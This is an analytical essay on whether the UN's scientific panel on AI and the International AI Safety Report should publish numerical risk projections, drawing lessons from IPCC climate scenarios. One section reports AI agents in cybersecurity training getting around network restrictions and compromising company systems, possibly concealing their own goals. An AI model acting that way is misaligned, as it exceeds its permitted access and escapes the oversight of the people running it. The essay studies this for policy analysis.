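# Should an international scientific panel on AI project risks or support policy dialogue?

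## What is the choice between projecting AI risk and supporting policy dialogue?

An international scientific assessment body is a group of experts that governments set up together to review what researchers know about a problem, so that governments can argue from the same evidence. Such bodies exist for climate change, biodiversity loss, ozone depletion and atomic radiation. Governments have set up two for artificial intelligence since 2023, but it is still undecided what they should produce. They could just summarize the existing evidence carefully for governments to discuss, or they could also publish numerical projections of what AI may be able to do and how much harm it may cause.

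The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the oldest of the three bodies that matter most for this question. It reviews climate research for 195 member governments in cycles of five to seven years. Its authors work out how the climate would respond to different paths of greenhouse-gas emissions, and government representatives approve the summary of each report line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

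The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI. The latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts, to assess both the risks and the opportunities of AI. The UN Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and presented it a few days later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties.

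### Who assesses, and for whom

Governments have a different role in each case. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is the resolution that created the UN Panel. Under it, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. For the AI Safety Report, the UK government alone wrote the procedure and gave the chair full editorial control, while other governments commented through an advisory panel. Member governments nominate the IPCC's experts.

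The intended readers are ministers, officials and negotiators, few of whom can check what they read. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its *Preliminary Report* that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. A ministry with no modellers of its own can only take a published figure on trust or ignore it.

In an assessment, experts review other people's research instead of doing their own. They judge which findings hold up, how firmly, and where they conflict. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and Pouget and colleagues recommend the same limit for the yearly report on advanced AI. This is still a lot of work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that one recent IPCC assessment took 234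 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

This division of labour is harder to apply to AI because there is much less research to review. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found relatively little scientific research on the risks of advanced AI, and suggested that an assessment body might have to stimulate more by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. Much of the newest work is never peer reviewed, and companies keep much of the data private. A panel that may only review projections therefore depends on others to produce good ones.

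Regulation is separate from both projecting risks and supporting dialogue. Ho and colleagues assign it to a different institution, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They model it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose certification matters because states can close their airspace to flights from places without it. An assessment body has no similar means of enforcement, so governments can read its report and do nothing.

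### Scenario, projection, forecast, risk estimate

The first three of these words mean roughly the same thing in everyday speech, but climate scientists define them differently, and their definitions apply quite well to AI.

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions. It may include numbers but usually doesn't include a probability. The IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary to its latest synthesis report, adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A projection is a calculated outcome that holds if the stated assumptions hold. For example, climate researchers run a scenario of future emissions through a climate model, and the warming it calculates is the projection.

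A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with a probability or a range. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a given starting point. A risk estimate gives how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

Suppose a government wants to know how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do in 2028. Experts could answer in any of the four forms. The wording and figures below are invented.

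- As a scenario: "By 2028 criminal groups rent AI agents that find and exploit software flaws with little expert help. Large companies use similar tools to repair their systems. Hospitals and town councils cannot keep up, and most of the damage falls on them."
- As a projection: "If AI-assisted attackers succeed 10,000 times in 2026, if that number doubles every year, and if a successful attack still costs its victim $500,000 on average, the damage in 2028 will be $20 billion."
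- As a forecast: "There is an 80% chance that AI-assisted attacks will do between $8 billion and $30 billion of damage in 2028."
- As a risk estimate: "There is a 1 in 200 chance that an AI-assisted attack will stop a large country's payment system for a week in 2028, and the damage would be about $40 billion."

The projection multiplies 10,000 attacks, doubled twice, by $500,000, which gives $20 billion. If the number of attacks grows by half each year instead, the result is $11.25 billion. Both figures follow from their assumptions. But a minister who asks which is closer to what will happen is asking for a forecast, and that requires someone to estimate how likely each growth rate is. If doubling is given a 30% chance and the slower rate 70%, the expected damage is 0.3 × $20 billion plus 0.7 × $11.25 billion, or about $13.9 billion. Those weights come from judgement, which may be very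 good, rather than from the projection's arithmetic.

A projection can easily become a prediction. According to the World Bank's glossary of climate terms, this happens once someone calls the projection "most likely". I expect readers to make most of these slips, for example by taking the middle of three curves in a report as what the experts expect.

The risk estimate needs to give both the probability of the loss and its size. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $200 million, which is small compared with the $20 billion of ordinary damage, yet a finance minister might well worry more about the payment system.

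Forecasts and projections also treat government action differently. A forecaster has to guess whether governments will pay for better security in hospitals before 2028. Someone making a projection can run the calculation with and without the spending and show the difference. Projections are often more useful to governments that are still deciding, even though they don't predict what will happen.

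The UN Panel has already published one loose projection. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, and adds that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The Panel states the condition but gives no date. The date depends heavily on the doubling time, because over two years, doubling every four months multiplies task length by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11.

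### Dialogue, and the rule against prescribing

Policy dialogue is a structured exchange in which governments question experts and one another about evidence and options. It can come after the experts have finished, as at the Global Dialogue, where the UN Panel presents its yearly report and governments discuss it for up to two days. It can also happen during the writing, as when IPCC delegates negotiate a summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues think this process has political value apart from the findings, because the people involved meet again in other negotiations.

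Both the IPCC and the UN Panel work under the rule that an assessment should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, which means it should inform choices without recommending one. In the invented example, a panel could write that a 30-day deadline for hospitals to install security fixes would cut projected damage from $20 billion to $18 billion, but not that governments should impose the deadline.

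So the rule allows numbers, and a panel can come close to breaking it without using any. The UN Panel calls platforms for structured dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it would benefit the UN, which created the Panel. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, advocated openly at the launch of the report, telling governments "Do not wait" in remarks that the United Nations (2026) published. He is a political officeholder, and the rule does not bind him.

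### What a panel can publish

The most cautious output a panel can produce is a summary of what studies have found and how far to trust them. The next most cautious is a list of disagreements, which is useful if the panel explains why experts disagree. For example, the UN Panel reports that economists' forecasts of productivity differ because they rest on different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how many new tasks it creates. A government can at least ask which assumptions fit its own economy.

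Qualitative scenarios go a step further. Experts need only agree that a story is plausible and consistent, and officials can then test their plans against it, for example by checking whether the hospital system would cope with the 2028 described above. For conditional projections, experts also need a model and defensible inputs, which in the cyber example are a count of AI-assisted attacks and an average cost. Probabilities of harm are the most demanding, because experts must also agree on how likely the assumptions are or else publish the spread of their opinions.

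A panel can combine these outputs. It can include other people's probabilities in its list of disagreements without endorsing any of them. It can also attach a probability to a conditional statement, as the IPCC does with the remaining carbon budget, which is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level with a given probability. Scientists calculate the budget and leave governments to decide what level of warming to accept and what chance of exceeding it.

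A panel can both project risks and support policy dialogue, as the IPCC does. Governments have to decide which outputs the panel produces, who makes them, and what happens to them afterwards. The panel could run its own models, review outside groups' models, or have scientists run calculations based on assumptions that governments choose.

Pouget and colleagues proposed one such arrangement in 2024, before the UN Panel existed. The UN and its member states would slowly write broad reports together, while a separate group of independent scientists would report every year on advanced AI. The independent group would produce the forecasts and scenarios, because governments could more easily politicise them if they took part in the drafting. The UN's reports would draw on the independent group's work. The UN chose differently in that its Panel had full discretion over the content of its first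 report and did not have to negotiate the text with governments.

### Why the numbers matter

Governments have limited money and attention, and numerical estimates help them compare risks. If a panel estimated that AI-assisted fraud would cause ten times as much damage as attacks on power grids, officials would have reason to address fraud first and to ask how the panel reached its estimate. Numbers also make it possible to set thresholds. A rule that developers must stop when a risk becomes intolerable means little until someone specifies how much risk is intolerable and how to measure it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists a proposed method for setting such thresholds with a Bayesian network, a model that links events by their probabilities. It also lists the validation of risk models as an open question, so thresholds are being proposed before researchers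 have settled how to check them.

The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act on it. Three years earlier, Ho and colleagues made the related point that without a widely accepted account of where AI development is heading, it is hard to prepare for risks that call for action in advance. A government that decides without that evidence is relying on somebody's expectations about the future, perhaps those of its own officials or of the companies that lobby it. If a panel declines to project risks, governments still use those expectations, and fewer people examine them.

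However, a number published by an international panel carries authority that its method may not deserve. The $20 billion figure above rests on three assumptions, which most people repeating the figure would leave out. Publishing numbers can also divide the governments that the panel is meant to bring together. Pouget and colleagues point out that many countries, including China, France and low-income countries, worry at least as much about missing the economic benefits of AI as about its dangers. Some of them would see a headline probability of catastrophe as an argument for slowing down a technology they do not yet have.

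Political pressure can also distort the figure. Pouget and colleagues write that government involvement may dilute the findings, particularly when a panel assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions about climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of compromise, but they do not test that accusation. Still, the incentive is easy to see, because a delegation that dislikes a policy can dispute the probability that would justify it without mentioning the policy.

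## What have the international AI assessments been asked to produce, and what have they published?

Resolution 79/325, which created the UN Panel, does not contain the words "forecast", "projection" or "scenario". The Panel's first report nevertheless extended a trend into the future, described AI's long-term direction and warned of catastrophe. This does not necessarily breach the Panel's mandate, because the wording gives the experts considerable discretion. The mandate came with no new money.

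### From an advisory body to a resolution

The Panel grew out of the work of a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General convened to advise him on AI. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, says the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments needed a factual basis grounded in science. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in 2024. In September of that year, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on digital technology in which they decided to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance.

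Diplomats took another eleven months to work out the terms. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, though delegations hoped for different things from it. According to the UN summary of the meeting, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, and asked for help in building expertise and a full say in global AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, and neither delegation asked for projections.

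Diplomats tightened the limit to non-military AI over successive drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution. In the second draft, they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the third, they applied the limit to the resolution itself, and in the fourth, of 17 July 2025, they also applied it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". They kept that wording, so the Panel cannot take up military AI on its own initiative.

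The Panel reads the limit broadly. Its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the misuse of chemistry and biology where it concerns the military. Any future risk estimate would have the same gap. An estimate of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks could count those caused by a lone extremist but not those caused by a state weapons programme, although a health ministry has to prepare for both. Cyberattacks would be even harder to divide into military and non-military, because criminals and military units can exploit the same software flaw.

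### Does the mandate allow original modelling?

The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary, all based on "synthesizing and analysing existing research". "Analysing" clearly covers some calculation, such as pooling the results of ten published studies or projecting a published growth rate to 2028. Building a new economic model or surveying experts for probabilities is much harder to reconcile with the text, because the Panel would then be producing new research.

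The Panel also has useful options in between. It could write its own qualitative scenarios from published findings, or ask several outside groups to run their models on the same assumptions and then review the published results. The resolution lets members consult outside experts informally and does not rule out either approach.

For now, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI settles such questions itself. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The secretariat can give "substantive support" if the Panel asks, which could in principle include running calculations.

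Funding is probably the tighter constraint. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff for the Panel within existing resources, and encouraged states, foundations and private companies to make voluntary contributions, which they must disclose. A team of modellers would therefore need donors. If AI companies paid for projections of the risks of AI, few people would trust them, even if the model was good.

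### The vote on the members

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, but this time it requested a recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN summary, the American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to attempts to "regulate or stifle" new technology, though the Panel has no power to regulate. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the delegate, Lauren Lovelace, also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes may influence, and criticised the selection for its lack of transparency.

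Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the Secretary-General made his list. Two of the members are American and two are Chinese. Ukraine abstained over Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said he has close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

These objections would also apply to any number the Panel published. By the Panel's figures, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters is in the United States, whose government already doubts the Panel's legitimacy. The US government could still check a literature review against the studies cited, but if a probability rested on the members' judgement, the obvious way to dispute it would be to attack the members.

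The same applies to conflicts of interest. Candidates had to disclose theirs, and members must keep doing so. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. Disclosure works tolerably well when members summarise published studies, but less well when they have to estimate how likely a product like their employer's is to cause a disaster.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. After the vote, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules.

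### What the Preliminary Report says about the future

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Four months is very little time for 40 people to cover everything from chatbots in health care to critical minerals, and parts of the report suffer for it. The report is still useful for judging how the Panel handles the future, because it contains several kinds of statement and the Panel is more careful with some than with others.

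The Panel's most careful projection is about the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The Panel states its assumption, "if this rate of improvement continues", so a reader can reject it.

Elsewhere the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drops the condition. Under "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories", it lists what to expect in the short, medium and long term, including networks of AI agents and systems capable of causal reasoning in the medium term, and "self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. The Panel doesn't say how many years each term covers, and it cites no study and gives no probability for the three stages. It calls these trajectories possible in the heading, but in the summary at the top of the same chapter it states without qualification that the field is advancing towards self-improving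 systems, which is a forecast that nobody could score.

The warning of catastrophe is even vaguer. The Panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. Both statements would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in a million, and a government would respond very differently to those two probabilities.

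The report does not include how worried the experts are, but its press release gives some indication. In the release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes one of its two co-chairs, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, as saying that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are "too high". That judgement requires some idea of how high the risk is and how much risk is acceptable, and the report provides neither. The panel left the probability out of its report, but a co-chair still brought the judgement into public debate on the day of publication.

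The Panel gives figures much more freely when it writes about the economy. It reports one estimate in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others in which AI raises GDP by 5% to 7% over the same period, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It also reports a large expert elicitation, a structured survey in which economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters gave estimates for the United States. All these figures come from other people's research, so the Panel's mandate clearly allows it to publish them. The Panel could also have listed published estimates of catastrophic risk and explained why they differ, if it had thought any of them good enough to discuss.

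But the Panel's handling of the economic figures is also a reason for caution. In the main text, it gives the survey's median for AI's contribution to productivity as about 1.2% a year by 2030, but in the footnote to that sentence, it gives 1.2% as total productivity growth. Productivity also grows without AI, so under the second reading AI's contribution would be much smaller.

A figure about jobs changed in a similar way. In the chapter on the economy, the Panel writes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary this becomes "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", which omits the country and changes the year. Neither error does much damage, but a probability of catastrophe would go through the same editing, and most ministers would read only the summary.

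### Where the Panel declines to conclude

The Panel also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about several areas, including productivity, labour markets, the use of AI in chemical and biological attacks, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

The Panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects close to zero. It takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies may also have measured different things, since the American figure covers the youngest workers in exposed jobs and the Panel describes the Danish effects as macroeconomic. Readers can see this possibility because the Panel says whom the American figure covers and reports the two findings separately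 instead of blending them into a single estimate.

Biological misuse is the clearest example of a risk the Panel takes seriously but does not quantify. The Panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentional pandemic "remain poorly understood". A government can learn from this which way the risk is moving and what the main unknown is, but it gets little help in deciding whether to spend ten million dollars or ten billion on protection.

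The list omits loss of control over AI systems, although the Panel writes elsewhere in the report that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. The Panel calls its entries examples, so the omission may not mean much. Still, a plain statement of what is unknown would have helped more on this risk than on any other in the report.

### Broad consensus

The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, and none of them has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. The Panel does not say how much agreement it required or which sentences were contested, even though it describes its job as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, for example, 39 members or 25 supported the warning of catastrophe.

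This rule is reasonable for summarizing studies, and it probably explains how 40 people from 37 or so countries could finish a text in four months. It would work badly for estimating probabilities. Suppose half the members put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 10. The average is about 5%, which none of them believes. They could easily agree on the phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which would conceal their hundredfold disagreement.

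### The evidence dilemma and the AI Safety Report

The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the idea of the evidence dilemma. Acting early is also risky, since a government may pass rules against a danger that never appears, or the wrong rules against one that does. Waiting is most dangerous when nobody can undo a step, such as the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Evidence after the release that the model helps criminals write malicious software would come too late to keep it from them.

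The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It mostly proposes better measurement, such as harder and more realistic tests, research into how AI models work internally, and databases of incidents that occur after release. These would shorten the wait for evidence but can't eliminate it, because tests and incident reports cover only systems that have already been built. A law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that nobody can test yet, so officials need some idea of what those systems will be able to do in order to draft it sensibly.

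The AI Safety Report has gone a little further in this direction. It began with an interim edition in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN Panel, it reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. The 2026 edition added scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, without endorsing any of them as a forecast. This gave governments scenarios to plan with, and the report's writers did not have to build a model or agree on a probability.

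The two bodies also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the AI Safety Report on the weaknesses of safety testing and on patchy governance, as well as on the evidence dilemma. This is fairly close to the arrangement Pouget and colleagues had proposed, but there is no formal link. The resolution does not mention the AI Safety Report, and if the report series ended, the UN Panel would have no obvious replacement for it.

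### What the Panel has published since July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. In it, the Panel uses a recent incident to examine how people could lose control of more capable agents. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

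It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It separates what the incident showed from what might follow, and says that uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but makes no recommendations. This is more disciplined than the trajectories in the July report.

A probability would have been hard to give because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two readings of the incident in the press release for the brief. The "default interpretation" is that the people in charge neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Better security should largely solve the problem if the first reading fully explains the incident, but if the second is right, the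 danger grows as agents become more capable. Any estimate of the risk depends on how much weight the experts give to each reading, which the Panel doesn't state.

There is also very little data for estimating the risk. Bengio says in the release that three conditions came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A simple risk model would multiply the chance of a misaligned goal by the chance that such an agent is capable enough, and then by the chance that its environment lets it act. Estimating each of these requires data on how often agents misbehave and over how many attempts. The Panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Nobody can estimate these probabilities until developers pool their records.

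At an event in New York on the same day, journalists asked Panel members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He called for a rational discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. His reply is sensible, but it would be more persuasive if the Panel had published how far its own experts disagree.

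The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. Before then, it plans briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. None of the announced topics is forecasting, although the Panel promises in its July report that its later analysis will "chart the trajectories" of AI. It also says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments that want projections could ask for them. They will have a formal opportunity at the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that session whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference.

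## How does the climate panel use scenarios, and how well have they worked?

The UN Panel has published very few projections so far, whereas the IPCC has used them since its first report in 1990. Climate projections combine physics with guesses about how people will behave. Some are now more than 50 years old, so researchers can compare them with the temperatures that followed and tell, to some extent, whether errors came from the physics or from the guesses about behavior.

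### From population to flood damage

Climate researchers take four steps to get from assumptions about society to estimates of damage. One example is the "medium" scenario, one of seven that climate modellers are running for the IPCC's seventh assessment. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, by the climate scientist Hausfather (2026), gives figures for it.

The modellers start with assumptions about population, the economy and policy. They take the first two from one of five storylines called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which include numerical projections. In the storyline behind the medium scenario, social and economic trends broadly continue and the population is 9.9 billion in 2100. On policy, the modellers assume that governments keep the climate measures they had in place in 2025 but don't carry out promises they haven't yet written into law.

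Modellers then enter these assumptions into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, technology and the environment. It calculates how people will produce energy and use land, and how much greenhouse gas will result. Many of these models find the cheapest way to reach a given goal, and modellers usually represent stricter climate policy as a higher price on carbon. For the medium scenario, a Dutch model called IMAGE projected emissions of 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, a little less than today's.

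Next, climate modellers calculate the warming. The most detailed programs, Earth system models, simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and often the carbon cycle, which determines how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. They need a lot of computing time, so Hausfather used a much simpler model to get an early result. It gave 2.9°C of warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C.

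Finally, other researchers estimate impacts by combining the projected heat and rainfall with the population and land use from the earlier steps. For example, they work out how many people will live where rivers flood.

Only the climate model is based mostly on physics. The scenarios start from social assumptions, and the integrated assessment model adds more, such as how fast solar panels get cheaper. Impact estimates depend on both natural science and human behavior, since heat damages crops but farmers may switch to other crops.

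The chain also runs in only one direction. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design of the new scenarios and asks modelling teams to leave out the effects of climate change on farming, energy use and economic growth. Otherwise, researchers who estimate impacts would count the same damage twice, and the economic models cover only some of the damage anyway. This is sensible, but it means that economies in the high-emissions scenario grow as if more than 3°C of warming did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that they can call such a scenario plausible only under that hypothetical assumption.

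### From author to "catalyst"

The IPCC used to build its own scenarios. In 1989, experts from one of its working groups wrote four, mainly to give climate modellers emissions to use as inputs. The IPCC asked for an update in 1991 and published six new scenarios in 1992, none of which included new climate policies. These were the first global scenarios to cover the full range of greenhouse gases, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme.

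For the third set, published in 2000, a team of 50 authors reviewed the literature, invited other researchers to contribute and produced 40 scenarios. They arranged the scenarios around four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. The IPCC used this set in its 2001 and 2007 reports.

By 2003, outside researchers were publishing many more scenarios, and the IPCC began to discuss what to do for its fifth report. The IPCC (2006) circulated a proposal from its chair before an April 2006 meeting in Mauritius. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *25th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-25)* (2006) lists emission scenarios among the subjects delegates acted on there. The delegates decided that the IPCC would stop coordinating and approving new scenarios. Researchers would build them instead, and the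 IPCC would be a "catalyst", mostly by sponsoring expert meetings.

When the IPCC gave up formal responsibility for scenarios in 2006, the people involved changed less than the procedure. Modellers founded a consortium to coordinate the work, and two of its three founders had helped write the scenarios of 2000. For a few years the modellers met almost every other month, partly at meetings that the IPCC sponsored, and the IPCC still influenced what they built. The UN Panel may only review existing research, which puts it in roughly the position the IPCC has been in since 2006, but it has no comparable community of modellers to rely on.

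These researchers first needed scenarios that climate modellers could run in time for the fifth report. They picked four published ones, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), and named each after its radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, it reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Policy also influenced the choice of scenarios. RCP2.6 was popular in climate negotiations because it fitted governments' goal of limiting warming to 2°C, though researchers checked the science before approving it.

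The SSP storylines took longer. Once they were ready, modellers could combine the five storylines with seven levels of forcing in a grid. A crop researcher can now study the same warming in a rich, cooperative world and in a poor, divided one. Climate modellers and economists can also work in parallel instead of waiting for each other.

### The seven new scenarios

About 40 scientists began work on the newest set of scenarios at a meeting in Reading in June 2023, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The public and an advisory group of around 80 people commented on drafts. The IPCC could comment too, but Van Vuuren says in McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather's *Factcheck* (2026) that the team treated its input like any other reviewer's. The design came out in April 2026 and the emissions data on 1 September.

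The warming figures below are Hausfather's early estimates, with 5–95% ranges in brackets. The first results from the Earth system models should arrive later this year.

| Scenario | What happens | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | As above until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
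| Medium | Governments keep the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | As in medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Governments aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then people remove more greenhouse gas than they emit | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming overshoots 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

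The top of the range has fallen a lot. The highest scenarios behind the IPCC's previous three reports give between 4.6°C and 4.9°C in the same simple model. The bottom has risen slightly because the lowest of the old scenarios had emissions falling fast from 2020, which did not happen. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates the modelling, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

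The new set also shortens the delay between the economic models and the finished climate runs. In the previous round this took from 2015 to 2020, so the first five years of the projections had already passed by the time the runs were finished. The new scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023. A five-year delay would be too long for an AI panel if, as the UN Panel reports, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every few months.

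### Ensembles and the word "likely"

An ensemble is a set of model runs that researchers compare to see how uncertain a result is. They can run one scenario through models from many research groups, which has been the basis of the IPCC's main projections since 2007. They can also start the same model several times from slightly different conditions, to see how much of a change is natural variation. Hausfather ran 841 versions of one simple model, all consistent with past warming and with the IPCC's view of how sensitive the climate is.

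The medium scenario leads to 4°C of warming by 2100 in about 3% of those versions, and by 2150 in 25%. These probabilities hold only if governments keep the policies of 2025 for the rest of the century. They describe how the climate might respond to a given set of emissions, but not how likely people are to produce those emissions.

The IPCC describes such results in words with fixed numerical meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2013, the IPCC gave a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C for late-century warming under RCP8.5. In its next report, it gave a very likely range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C for SSP5-8.5, the successor to that scenario. The two ranges are almost equally wide, but the later one is a much stronger claim because it leaves at most a 10% chance of being wrong, rather than up to 34%. Readers who overlook the word "very" will miss this difference.

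Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, recommends learning from this practice and describes it as an honest way to write about uncertainty when experts can't reach a consensus. This approach would improve on the UN Panel's vague warning of catastrophe. But the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so using it for a global disaster would not distinguish a chance of 1 in 200 from a chance of 1 in a million.

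### Seventeen old projections

The best test of climate projections so far is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They compared each of 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's end if that came sooner.

First they compared the projected warming with the observed warming. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 projections matched, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

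This comparison is a little unfair to the climate models, because a modeller can get the physics right and the emissions wrong. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, gives the example of old projections that assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2020, which was much too high. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing. They expressed it as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause:

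implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose a modeller in 1980 projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of extra forcing. People then emitted less than expected, so forcing rose by only 0.9 watts and temperature by 0.45°C. The projected warming was a third too high, but the physics was right, because the formula gives 1.85°C for both the projection and the observations.

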